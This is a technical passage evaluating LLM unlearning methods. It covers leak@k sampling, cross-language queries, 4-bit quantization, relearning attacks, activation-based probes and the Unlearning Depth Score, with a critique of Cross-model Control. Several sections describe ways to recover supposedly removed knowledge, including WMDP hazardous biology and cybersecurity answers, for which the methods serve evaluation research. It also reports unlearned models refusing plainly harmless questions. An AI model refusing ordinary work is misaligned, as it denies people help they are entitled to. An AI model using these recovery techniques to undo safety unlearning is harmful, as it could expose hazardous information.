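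Paraphrase scores must be measured before unlearning as well as after, because a model may never have been able to answer the reworded question. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B on invented facts such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." Before any unlearning, its average score was 0.95 on the trained sentences and 0.47 on paraphrases such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry." On an extended version of TOFU, the two scores were 0.99 and 0.12. An evaluator who saw only a paraphrase score of 0.12 after unlearning could easily attribute it to the unlearning method, even though the score was already that low beforehand.

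### Asking many times

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Deployed systems usually sample, so less likely answers appear too. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure

leak@k = expected score of the most revealing answer among k sampled answers

If each answer scores 1 for revealing the fact and 0 otherwise, the expected highest score among k answers is the chance that at least one of them reveals it. A model that reveals a fact in 2% of its answers will usually pass a test that uses greedy decoding, but it has a 92% chance of revealing it at least once in 128 answers.

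The table shows the percentage of TOFU questions on which at least one answer from a 1B Llama model revealed the fact. RULE, the paper's own method, looks for leaking answers during unlearning and adds them to the forget set.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retain-only | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
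| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The retain-only model seems to leak 62.2% of the answers, although it never saw them. With enough attempts, a model guesses many genres and occupations correctly. One question based on MUSE's news articles is which bus route number will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A retain-only model gave the right number, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

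With the retain-only model as the baseline, NPO leaves 31% of the original gap with one sampled answer and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that a single answer misses, but the raw figure of 74.5% greatly overstates the amount. RULE's score of 4.1% is far below the retain-only model's, which on this benchmark means over-forgetting.

### Asking in other languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its fictional authors in one language, trained it to forget 1% of them in one language, and asked about them in all five. A second model judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

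Forgetting transferred unevenly between languages. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions. Unlearning in Turkish lowered that score by 95 points, unlearning in English by 55 and unlearning in Chinese by only 17. Transfer was strongest between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German.

A low score in another language can also be misleading. The model trained in English scored only 11 on German questions before any unlearning, so the score had little room to fall. But when Xiang and colleagues instructed it to answer German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently process the questions and retrieve the answers, but couldn't produce them in German. A cross-language test should therefore vary the question language and the answer language separately.

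Skow and colleagues did this for 174 combinations of language and script, with three model families and a retain-only version of every fine-tuned model. For each combination they calculate

access left = (unlearned − retain-only) / (fine-tuned − retain-only)

where each term is the likelihood of the right answer. To compare methods fairly, they stopped each one when it had removed an average of at least 95% of the gap in the languages used for unlearning. At that point RMU had removed about 100% in the unlearning language, but an average of only 63.5% when both question and answer were in another language. In the worst language, 75.4% of the access was left. SimNPO left 49.2% in its worst language and gradient difference 26.2%. Gradient difference also removed 110.5% on average in other languages, so it pushed many answers below the retain-only level.

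Some of these percentages are probably noisy. Fine-tuning had raised the likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 in the training language but by an average of only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, so the denominators are often small.

Cross-language tests matter particularly for Cross-model Control (CMC), because its delta model does not adjust tokens from languages missing from its vocabulary. A receiving model might therefore refuse to name an author in English but give the name in Chinese characters.

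### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model to 4 bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each group of weights then has only 16 possible values. This can accidentally undo unlearning. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. These averages cover only methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities. They exclude plain gradient ascent, whose forgetting appeared to survive quantization only because the method had ruined the model.

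The control is to quantize a retain-only model as well. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) ran this control on MUSE's news articles. The retain-only model's verbatim memory score changed by 0.2 points, to 20.06, while the score of a model unlearned with SimNPO rose by 29.55 points, to 37.58. Quantization alone can't supply the text of an article, so the SimNPO model must still have held it after unlearning.

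However, *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of this recovery to a technical fault in how researchers train unlearned models. During training, popular unlearning software stores weights in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits. If an update is smaller than half the distance to the next number the format can store, the weight rounds back to its old value. In one widely used program, about 83% of the weights never changed. The updates that survived were mostly to weights near zero, where the storable numbers are closer together, and some kinds of 4-bit quantization erase those changes.

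Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding rule. Stochastic rounding moves a weight up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small updates on average. After 4-bit quantization, the verbatim memory score was 0.09 with this rule and 30.21 without it. Because these models had forgotten too much, they repeated the comparison with models stopped earlier. Quantization raised their score by 24.9 points under ordinary rounding and by 2.1 under stochastic rounding.

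Recovery after quantization is good evidence that the information was still there, but a lack of recovery is only weak evidence that it is gone, because unlearning's changes to the weights may have been large enough to survive the rounding. The result also depends on the type of 4-bit quantization. Models that recovered strongly under one version of GPTQ, a common method, hardly recovered under another, so evaluators should name the exact version.

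### Teaching the model again

Relearning, which Dorna and colleagues used to test metrics, can also test whether a model still contains the information. If unlearning removed it, the model should need about as much training to learn it as a retain-only model would. Much faster recovery suggests that the information was still in the weights and that the training only made it accessible again.

Test questions must cover facts that the relearning data don't contain, because otherwise the model can learn the answers from those data. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, divided the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both parts, retrained on 80% of the material and tested on the other 20%. On WMDP cybersecurity questions that the retraining did not cover, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% originally,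 28.7% after unlearning with RMU and 54.6% after relearning, so it regained 90% of what it had lost.

Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation. They found that unlearning mostly changes a model's internal activity along a few dominant directions, which many examples share. Retraining on some examples reverses this change, which brings back the others too. When they targeted the less prominent directions instead, the best combination of methods had a score of 25.9%, which rose to only 31.6% after relearning.

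In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on TOFU. For every method, training the unlearned model on 20 forget-set examples brought back many of the other forgotten answers. They also compared the log-probabilities of the right token and the most probable wrong token at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model still favoured the right token more than a model trained only on the retain set did.

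Their remedy adds training that keeps pushing this margin down, and it lowered average ROUGE after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. I'm not convinced this is better unlearning. A retain-only Llama 2 13B scored 0.39 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and although the models and settings differ, 0.18 looks too low. On the 1B models, the remedy left the average margin about 31 log units below the retain-only model's, so it may resist relearning because it pushes the margin too far.

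### How relearning can mislead

Relearning can also teach a model facts that seem unrelated to the training examples. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly, even though the model had no earlier knowledge to recover, probably again because the invented authors resemble one another.

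A retain-only model given the same training would show how much of a gain comes from such patterns. Dorna and colleagues' robustness score includes this comparison, but many relearning studies leave it out.

The sentence form of the relearning data also matters. *BLUR* (2025) reported that relearning works better when the data overlap more with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of greater overlap disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as text about the characters.

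In one experiment, researchers made a model forget the full names of some fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it in two ways. Training on other facts about the same authors did little to recover the names. Training on questions about other authors' full names worked much better. Unlearning seems to have suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names, so training on the phrase was enough to recover them.

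This result is good evidence that the information was only hidden, because the retraining data never contained the names and nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace and a date. It also means that an evaluator who retrains only on related topics may miss information the model retains. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning, the names stayed hidden after 50 unlearning steps.

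### The argument that existing tests are inconclusive

Feng and colleagues criticize the tests in use by 2025 more broadly, arguing that a test may put information into the model and that its result may depend on the format of the questions.

Feng and colleagues' first argument applies even to prompts. An earlier study used an automated search to find a 100-token prompt that made an unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions again, with nearly 55% accuracy. They calculate that a prompt of this length can carry about 1,500 bits, while the right answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-choice questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers.

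I find this calculation less persuasive than their other evidence, because the search used fewer than ten questions and so had no access to the answers to the rest. They also used a model that had memorised the test to find a prompt, then gave that prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the prompt may only have helped the original model use biology it already knew.

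The second argument is stronger. With the automatically found prompt, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Relearning showed a similar pattern, especially after NPO. Models regained most of their accuracy when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the four letters, but much less when it compared those of the answers' full text. On another test, NPO appeared to reduce the model's knowledge in one format and increase it in another.

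Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test can add and reporting leakage in several formats. Their criticism about added information is hardest to answer for WMDP, because no retain-only model exists to measure it. On TOFU, a retain-only control can separate information added by the test from knowledge that remained in the model. A test in the wrong format can also miss knowledge that is still there.

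### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an answer from a model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If it succeeds where the model gives no answer, the model may still contain the information. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* reported such latent knowledge in the Harry Potter model. But a probe also learns from its own training data, so it needs the same control as relearning. Its success is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it does better on the unlearned model than on a retain-only one.

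Xiang and colleagues recovered forgotten answers without training on the forgotten facts. They compared hidden states before and after unlearning and found little change in the early and middle layers. They then made a copy of the model forget a different group of authors and recorded the average change in each layer. Subtracting this change from the hidden states of the first unlearned model recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B.

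As a control, Xiang and colleagues subtracted random changes of the same size, which helped much less. The recorded change came from other authors, so it could hardly have supplied the missing facts. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence of suppression, though it covers only the smallest TOFU forget set. The recovery figures are also best cases, because they chose the strength of the intervention using the forgotten questions.

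### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this kind of evidence into the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model, or from another model, to see their effect. UDS uses it with a full model trained on all the data, a retain-only model and the unlearned model.

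First, an evaluator gives the full model a question with its correct answer and records the log-probability of the answer's key words, such as "historical fiction". The evaluator then replaces the hidden states in one layer with the retain-only model's and measures how far the log-probability falls (Δ₁). A large Δ₁ means the full model holds something in that layer that the retain-only model lacks. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and keeps those where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05.

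Next, the evaluator does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states and records the fall, Δ₂. If the full model can still work out the answer from those states, Δ₂ is close to zero. For each layer,

share erased = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1

The UDS is the average share erased across layers, with more weight on layers where Δ₁ is larger. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if it is as absent as in the retain-only model.

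In one example, Lee and colleagues tested a model trained to say it didn't know an author's genre. At layer 13, the retain-only model's hidden states lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, so unlearning had erased 23% of the knowledge there. The score across all layers was 0.21, compared with 0.80 from the logit lens, a simpler method that passes each layer's hidden states straight to the output layer. Unlearning had apparently rearranged the information so that the output layer couldn't read it directly, although the full model's later layers still could.

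Lee and colleagues compared the UDS with 19 other metrics, using Dorna and colleagues' test on a 1B Llama model and TOFU's 10% forget set. They added 150 unlearned models from eight methods to test robustness. The table shows some of the results.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
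| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The UDS ranked first, and extraction strength was again the best of the metrics that need only the model's output. CKA, which measures how similar two models' representations are overall, ranked last of the 20 metrics. Representations can change a great deal without losing a fact, so a general comparison with the retain-only model's representations is a weak test of erasure.

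The truth ratio and ROUGE did much worse than in Dorna and colleagues' results, partly because Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formula. The new formula penalises unexpected falls in a score as well as rises. For example, it penalises a fall in ROUGE that occurs because quantization has made the model's writing worse.

The ranking comes from the metric's own developers and covers one small model and one dataset. The UDS also can't detect over-forgetting, because it is capped at 1. Its scale requires a retain-only model, though leaving out the first step barely changed the ranking of the 150 models (rank correlation 0.994).

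Even so, many weight-changing methods seem to leave much of the information in the model. A UDS of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the data from models that had not. Lee and colleagues took the best version of each of the eight methods, chosen without using the UDS, and only two scored above 0.77. Gradient difference scored 0.52, and a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know" scored 0.25.

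### What a logit module can claim

All eight of those methods change the model's weights, but CMC and offset unlearning don't, so most tests that use weights or hidden states have predictable results for these two.

The correction comes after the receiving model's last layer, so the model's hidden states are the same with and without it. Copying them into the full model therefore changes nothing, Δ₂ is zero in every layer, and the UDS is 0. A probe would give the same results as before unlearning. Relearning is unnecessary because anyone with the weights can switch off the module. For Llama 2 13B, this would return the forget-set ROUGE from CMC's 0.00 to the original 1.00.

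A quantization test could suggest that the information is gone even if it isn't. The transfer doesn't change the receiving model's weights, so rounding them has no changes to reverse, and the combined system might pass easily. A pass would show only that the correction still works on a quantized model. The evaluator should also quantize the small model by itself, because its training produces the forgetting.

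The most that a developer can claim for such a method is that the combined system, as tested, suppresses the information.

An operator could argue that hiding the information with a module is enough for a model behind an API. Users can only send and receive text, so they can't remove the module, and they use the same system that evaluators tested. Methods that change the weights often leave recoverable knowledge too, as the UDS results show, so they may be no safer for API users. A module is also easier to correct if it blocks too much.

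This is a reasonable defence, but the operator has to show that the combined system withholds the information when users reword their questions, ask repeatedly or change language. CMC's three TOFU scores don't cover repeated sampling or other languages. CMC gives the correct answers very low probability, which suggests that sampling would rarely reproduce them word for word, but this is also the sign of over-forgetting. If the operator lowers α to get closer to a retain-only model, leaks may become more common. A leak in 2% of answers matters when thousands of people can ask, so the operator would need to repeat the tests after lowering α.

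The defence also depends on whether the API lets customers fine-tune the receiving model. If it does, they start from a model that still knows the data, and their training may strengthen the forgotten answers beyond what a fixed correction can cancel. Yoon and colleagues warn that providers may screen fine-tuning data for sensitive topics but miss harmless-looking examples that share the forgotten material's sentence form. Their experiments changed the weights during unlearning, so recovery rates may differ for a module, but an operator who allows fine-tuning ought to test whether the forgotten answers return.

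The API also doesn't protect the data from people who can reach the weights. An employee could run the model without the module, another team could build a product on the same weights, or someone could steal or publish them. Skow and colleagues say that guardrails and other measures applied while a model runs likewise give limited protection once users have the parameters. An operator whose system passes the output tests can fairly say that its service is unlikely to reveal a person's address while the module is running, but not that the model no longer contains the address.

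## What the change costs in other abilities

A forgetting score means little without scores for what the model should still know, because a model that answers every question with nonsense has completely forgotten the forget set along with everything else. TOFU tests the remaining knowledge with three more question sets, each less like the forget set than the last: the invented authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts about the world.

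### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

If one method retains more than another but forgets less, it may be better or may simply have stopped earlier. To account for this when testing offset unlearning on Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues compared the other scores only after bringing every method's forget-set ROUGE close to the retrained model's 38.9.

They tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation (which penalises departures from the original model's predictions) and relabelling (which trains the model to reply with something like "I don't have that information"). They applied each of these four training objectives directly to the 13B model and through a pair of 7B models. The table gives ROUGE scores.

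| Model | Forget set | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, direct | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent, offset | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Gradient difference, direct | 38.9 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 80.4 |
| Gradient difference, offset | 38.1 | 53.4 | 60.6 | 83.2 |
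| KL minimisation, direct | 39.8 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 83.3 |
| KL minimisation, offset | 39.6 | 46.1 | 80.4 | 84.9 |
| Relabelling, direct | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| Relabelling, offset | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

Direct training kept more knowledge of the retained authors under all four objectives, by 3 to 13 points. Offset unlearning did far better on real authors with gradient ascent and KL minimisation, and slightly worse with the other two objectives. It also did better in 12 of 16 comparisons on four general benchmarks of science and common sense, but most of those gaps were under one point.

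Neither approach preserves other abilities nearly as well as retraining, which hardly reduced them. With the first three objectives, forgetting 10 authors lowered the score for the other 190 by roughly 40 to 55 points.

Relabelling seems to harm other abilities much less, but the relabelled models still gave the forget-set answers a probability score above 90, compared with 15 for the retrained model. Their ROUGE matched the target only because they had learned to say something else. A matched comparison should therefore check a second measure of forgetting. Offset unlearning with gradient ascent passes this check, with the same probability score as the retrained model.

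### Cross-model Control's other columns

Wu and colleagues did not match their methods on forgetting. The table gives their ROUGE scores for the other question sets.

| Model | Question set | Before | Direct tuning | CMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | Retained authors | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| | Real authors | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| | World facts | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 13B | Retained authors | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
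| | Real authors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| | World facts | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Retained authors | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| | Real authors | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| | World facts | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

On every model, CMC preserved scores on the retained authors better than direct tuning did, and the two receiving models lost less than the source model. On real authors, however, scores fell 9 to 12 points with CMC and only 2 to 5 with direct tuning.

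The likely reason is that the delta model trained on the retained authors for 20 passes, while nothing in its training protected real authors. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a similar problem in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. They trained a model to forget Isaac Newton's biography and retain other texts, including Aristotle's biography. After five passes, the model still gave Aristotle's birthplace correctly but answered that it didn't know Geoffrey Hinton's, which the retain set didn't cover. After ten passes, its answers about all three men had become "Christmas Christmas Christmas", presumably because Newton was born on Christmas Day.

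The damage CMC does on questions about real authors may be mostly in the text the model writes. The probability and truth-ratio scores for these questions moved by at most 0.02, so the combined system could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. It may refuse some of the questions or produce broken text because they resemble the questions it learned to suppress. Confirming this would require reading the answers.

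### Strength as a dial

Wu and colleagues say that raising α in CMC hides more of the sensitive information but may also lose information the model needs. When Huang and colleagues varied the same setting for offset unlearning, scores for the retained authors fell along with the forget-set scores as α rose. Scores for real authors and world facts fell less at first, but all four scores got worse once α exceeded the value used in training.

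Each setting of an unlearning method gives one point on a curve of forgetting against retained ability, and two methods' curves can cross. Huang and colleagues found that, with gradient ascent, direct training had the better balance when the model had forgotten only a little, and offset unlearning had the better balance when it had forgotten more. A comparison at a single point could therefore favor either method.

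Unequal forgetting weakens Wu and colleagues' comparison of CMC with offset unlearning. CMC forgot far more than the offset system, but it also retained more (0.97 against 0.53 on the retained authors), so it would probably still lead if a lower α reduced its forgetting to the same level.

But some of that lead may come from the training set-up. When Wu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 13B directly, it scored 0.85 on the retained authors, with a forget-set score of 0.03. Huang and colleagues' directly tuned version, apparently trained with the same objective, scored only 0.57 on the retained authors and forgot much less. With KL minimisation and the same number of authors to forget, Ji and colleagues' 7B offset-unlearning model scored zero on the retained authors, while Huang and colleagues' 13B system scored 46. Ji and colleagues reported whichever training pass had the highest forget quality,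 regardless of the damage it had done.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, make methods comparable by partly undoing each one:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × weights before unlearning + m × weights after unlearning

They choose m so that every method retains about the same amount, then compare extraction strength on the forget set. Before this adjustment, gradient ascent removed more than NPO but retained less. Afterwards, NPO was better overall. *GRU* (2025) uses the same procedure at fixed retention levels of 85%, 90% and 95%. A logit method doesn't need the mixing step because lowering α has a similar effect.

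The drawback is that the method with the lowest extraction strength ranks first, even if it has forgotten more than a retrained model would. Wang and colleagues left out measures that need a retrained model because retraining takes so much compute. On TOFU it takes little, so Huang and colleagues' approach of comparing retention at a fixed level of forgetting seems safer. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri instead vary the strength of unlearning and compare the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing a single point on the curve, but it gives weight to settings that nobody would use.

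Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested nine methods on models that handle images and text. Without proper tuning, many configurations reduced performance on the retain set as much as on the forget set. When each method was tuned separately, plain gradient difference had the best overall balance. Wang and colleagues likewise found that older methods could outperform many newer ones when properly tuned.

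### Fluency and refusals

Tests of factual knowledge can miss damage to a model's writing. One check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 10% on average (a geometric mean).

Ji and colleagues measured the effect on other abilities after making Mistral 7B forget passages from the Harry Potter novels. The original model had a perplexity of 9.8 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 66.9% on six general benchmarks. Applying gradient ascent with a KL penalty directly to the model raised perplexity to 17.6 and lowered accuracy to 55.4%. Offset unlearning with the same objective raised perplexity to 58.5 and lowered accuracy to 53.8%, so it made the system far worse at predicting ordinary text even though accuracy was almost the same as with the direct method. Their own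 method, Unlearning from Logit Difference, left both measures almost unchanged from the original model.

Summary scores can also hide losses. Ji and colleagues report that their method loses none of TOFU's model utility, which is true to two decimal places, but on the largest forget set, ROUGE for the retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9.

Liao and colleagues had a judge model rate answers from 0 to 10 for readability, specificity (how directly and accurately an answer addresses the question) and logic. After unlearning WMDP's hazardous biology, gradient ascent tied for the best result on the usual multiple-choice measure: the model got 76% of answers wrong, about the same as guessing. But the judge scored the resulting model's answers to harmless questions 0.00 on all three scales. Models this broken also tend to choose option A whatever the question, so when Liao and colleagues moved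 the right answers from A to D, gradient ascent's forgetting score rose to 100%.

Small differences in these ratings are less reliable. The model unlearned with RMU scored 7.15 for readability and the original model 5.53, and it is hard to see why unlearning would have improved its writing.

A model can also stay fluent but refuse so often that it becomes useless. Liao and colleagues train their model to reason about whether a question is off limits before it refuses. Without this reasoning, the model declined to explain a term from Tendai Buddhism on the grounds that the text contained "sensitive biological information". Its readability was 7.53, slightly higher than with reasoning, but its specificity fell from 2.56 to 0.15. In another test, they widened the forbidden topic from author profiles to personal information, and the model refused to say when the first iPhone came out or when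 the Titanic sank. Evaluators can detect this problem by asking plainly harmless questions and counting the refusals.

Liao and colleagues' ratings for forgetting are less useful for comparing methods because they reward clear refusals and helpful suggestions of other topics, which the team's own method trains a model to write. A second judge gave scores within 0.6 points of the first, but it used the same criteria. The team also rated forgetting on TOFU's questions about real authors, which a model is supposed to keep answering. Specificity on world facts fell from 8.61 to 4.23 with the smallest forget set and to 1.17 with the largest.

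Unlearning can damage abilities unrelated to the forget set. Liao and colleagues tested models on GSM8K's arithmetic problems after unlearning 5% of TOFU's fictional authors. The models trained with gradient ascent and gradient difference solved 0.2% and 3.9% of the problems, while those trained with three other methods solved between 42% and 47%. The paper doesn't give the original model's score, so the loss for those three is unknown.

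### Instruction following after unlearning

Unlearning can undo some of what instruction tuning achieved. *RapidUn* (2025) tested unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on IFEval and found that they met fewer constraints than before unlearning, especially when an answer had to meet every constraint under strict checking.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that fine-tuning a model on TOFU or MUSE, so that it has something to forget, substantially lowers its IFEval score even before unlearning. An evaluator therefore needs scores from before the fine-tuning, after it and after unlearning. Otherwise the evaluator may blame the unlearning method for damage done by the fine-tuning, or underestimate a serious loss because the starting score was already low.

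Small tests can also fail to detect a real loss. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* compares two unlearned models on 13 general measures and finds no difference larger than 1.2 standard errors. One difference was a 3.7-point drop on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, where the standard error was about 5.5 points. That result is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss that programmers would notice. Both models had been through unlearning, so the comparison doesn't show how unlearning itself affected these abilities.

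Wu and colleagues tested instruction tuning and unlearning in separate experiments, so their results don't show whether the delta model that suppresses a receiving model's answers about TOFU's fictitious authors also makes that model worse at following instructions.

### Finding damage without knowing where to look

Benchmarks find damage only in the subjects they cover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case in which 11 of 12 saved models did at least as well as the original on WMDP, so they seemed to have forgotten nothing. In six of those 11, the changes were mainly collateral.

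In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for side effects by comparing a model's activations before and after unlearning. They run about 200 million tokens of general text through both versions and train a small network to break the activations down into features, such as mentions of statistical significance. They then check which features became weaker or stronger. A language model describes each of these features and assigns it to a subject, and those subjects are the predicted side effects.

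For three models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material, the predictions agreed with the actual changes in MMLU subject scores 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random guessing. But when most subjects are unharmed, accuracy can be high even if the method misses damage. In a related test on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, the method was 92.2% accurate but missed 37% of the damaged subjects. It also needs the finished model, so developers can't use it to predict damage in advance. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to do this by using the forget set and the evaluation data to estimate which knowledge unlearning is likely to damage.

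Applying Kassem and colleagues' method to the receiving model would miss all of a logit module's side effects. CMC leaves that model's activations unchanged for any given text, so the method would find no difference, even though ROUGE on real authors fell by 12 points on Llama 2 13B. An evaluator would have to compare the final logits with and without the module on a wide range of ordinary text, then read the answers where the logits differ most.

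## Comparing gains across several models

A change trained once and applied to several models produces a separate gain for each. Readers will want to know which model benefited most, whether the differences are real and whether another model would benefit too. The main results for Cross-model Control (CMC) are a good example because Wu and colleagues scored all four large models on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with the same judge and baseline.

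### One table, several rankings

The scores in the table are win rates in per cent. The last column gives the gain in log-odds, where the log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The regression used to compute length-controlled win rates also uses this scale. A rise from 4% to 8% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 68%.

| Model | Untouched | With delta model | Directly tuned | Gain in points | Gap recovered | Gain in log-odds |
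|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 4.22 | 30.41 | 68.18 | 26.2 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.34 | 39.04 | 75.16 | 33.7 | 48% | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.55 | 49.81 | out of memory | 38.3 | undefined | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.83 | 33.29 | 79.91 | 26.5 | 36% | 1.9 |

The first row shows how well the delta model works on Llama 2 7B, the model it was trained alongside, so it does not measure transfer. Llama 2 13B gained more than Llama 2 7B, which means that transferring the delta model to a larger model in the same family caused no visible loss.

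Wu and colleagues report a gain of 31.51 points for the 13B model, but their scores give a gain of 33.70. The reported gain would be correct if the unmodified model had scored 7.53 instead of 5.34. The model recovered 47% or 48% of the gap, depending on which figure is right, so the error makes little difference.

The 70B model has the largest raw gain and the source model has the smallest. The 70B model ranks third when gains are measured in log-odds. Mistral's raw gain is slightly larger than the source model's, but it is a smaller share of the gain from direct tuning because direct tuning works so well on Mistral.

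Without a directly tuned score, the 70B model's share can only be bounded. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so the share is at least 38.26 / (100 − 11.55), or 43%. If direct tuning works at least as well on the 70B model as on the 13B model, the share is at most 60%. The 70B model probably recovered the largest share, since direct tuning would have to score above 90.8% to put its share below the 13B model's.

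Wu and colleagues conclude that more capable receiving models follow instructions better with the delta model. That is true within the Llama 2 family, but Mistral 7B scores almost six points lower than Llama 2 13B with the delta model, even though it scores higher both untuned and directly tuned. The token mapping may be responsible, or the learned shift may suit Llama models better.

### Error bars from the existing verdicts

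CMC's results have no error bars. Wu and colleagues explain that they did not repeat the experiments because GPT-4 was too expensive as a judge. However, the most common kind of error bar needs no further judging. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. If each answer scores 0 or 1, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

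SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 805 prompts, the four scores with the delta model have standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The standard error of a gain is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two scores, which is about 2 points for each model. Gains of 26 to 38 points are far too large to come from the choice of prompts. The differences between the gains are less certain. The 13B model gained 7.5 points more than the source model, with a standard error of 2.6, so that difference is probably real. The 70B model's lead of 4.6 points over the 13B model has a standard error of 2.8 and could be chance. The same method gives each share of the gap a standard error of 2.5 to 3 percentage points, and only the difference in share between Llama 2 13B and Mistral is clearly larger than the noise.

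Repeating the training would also have added little to the cost of judging. At AlpacaEval's estimate of $14 per 1,000 comparisons, scoring all four models after retraining the delta model would cost about $45.

### Which ablation claims survive

Wu and colleagues also ran ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. To compare delta models of different sizes, they used only the first 50 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points.

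| Delta model and prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15M parameters, first 50 | 40 | 50 | 72 | 52 |
| 42M parameters, first 50 | 54 | 64 | 82 | 50 |
| 110M parameters, first 50 | 54 | 66 | 74 | 54 |
| 110M parameters, all 805 | 30 | 39 | 50 | 33 |

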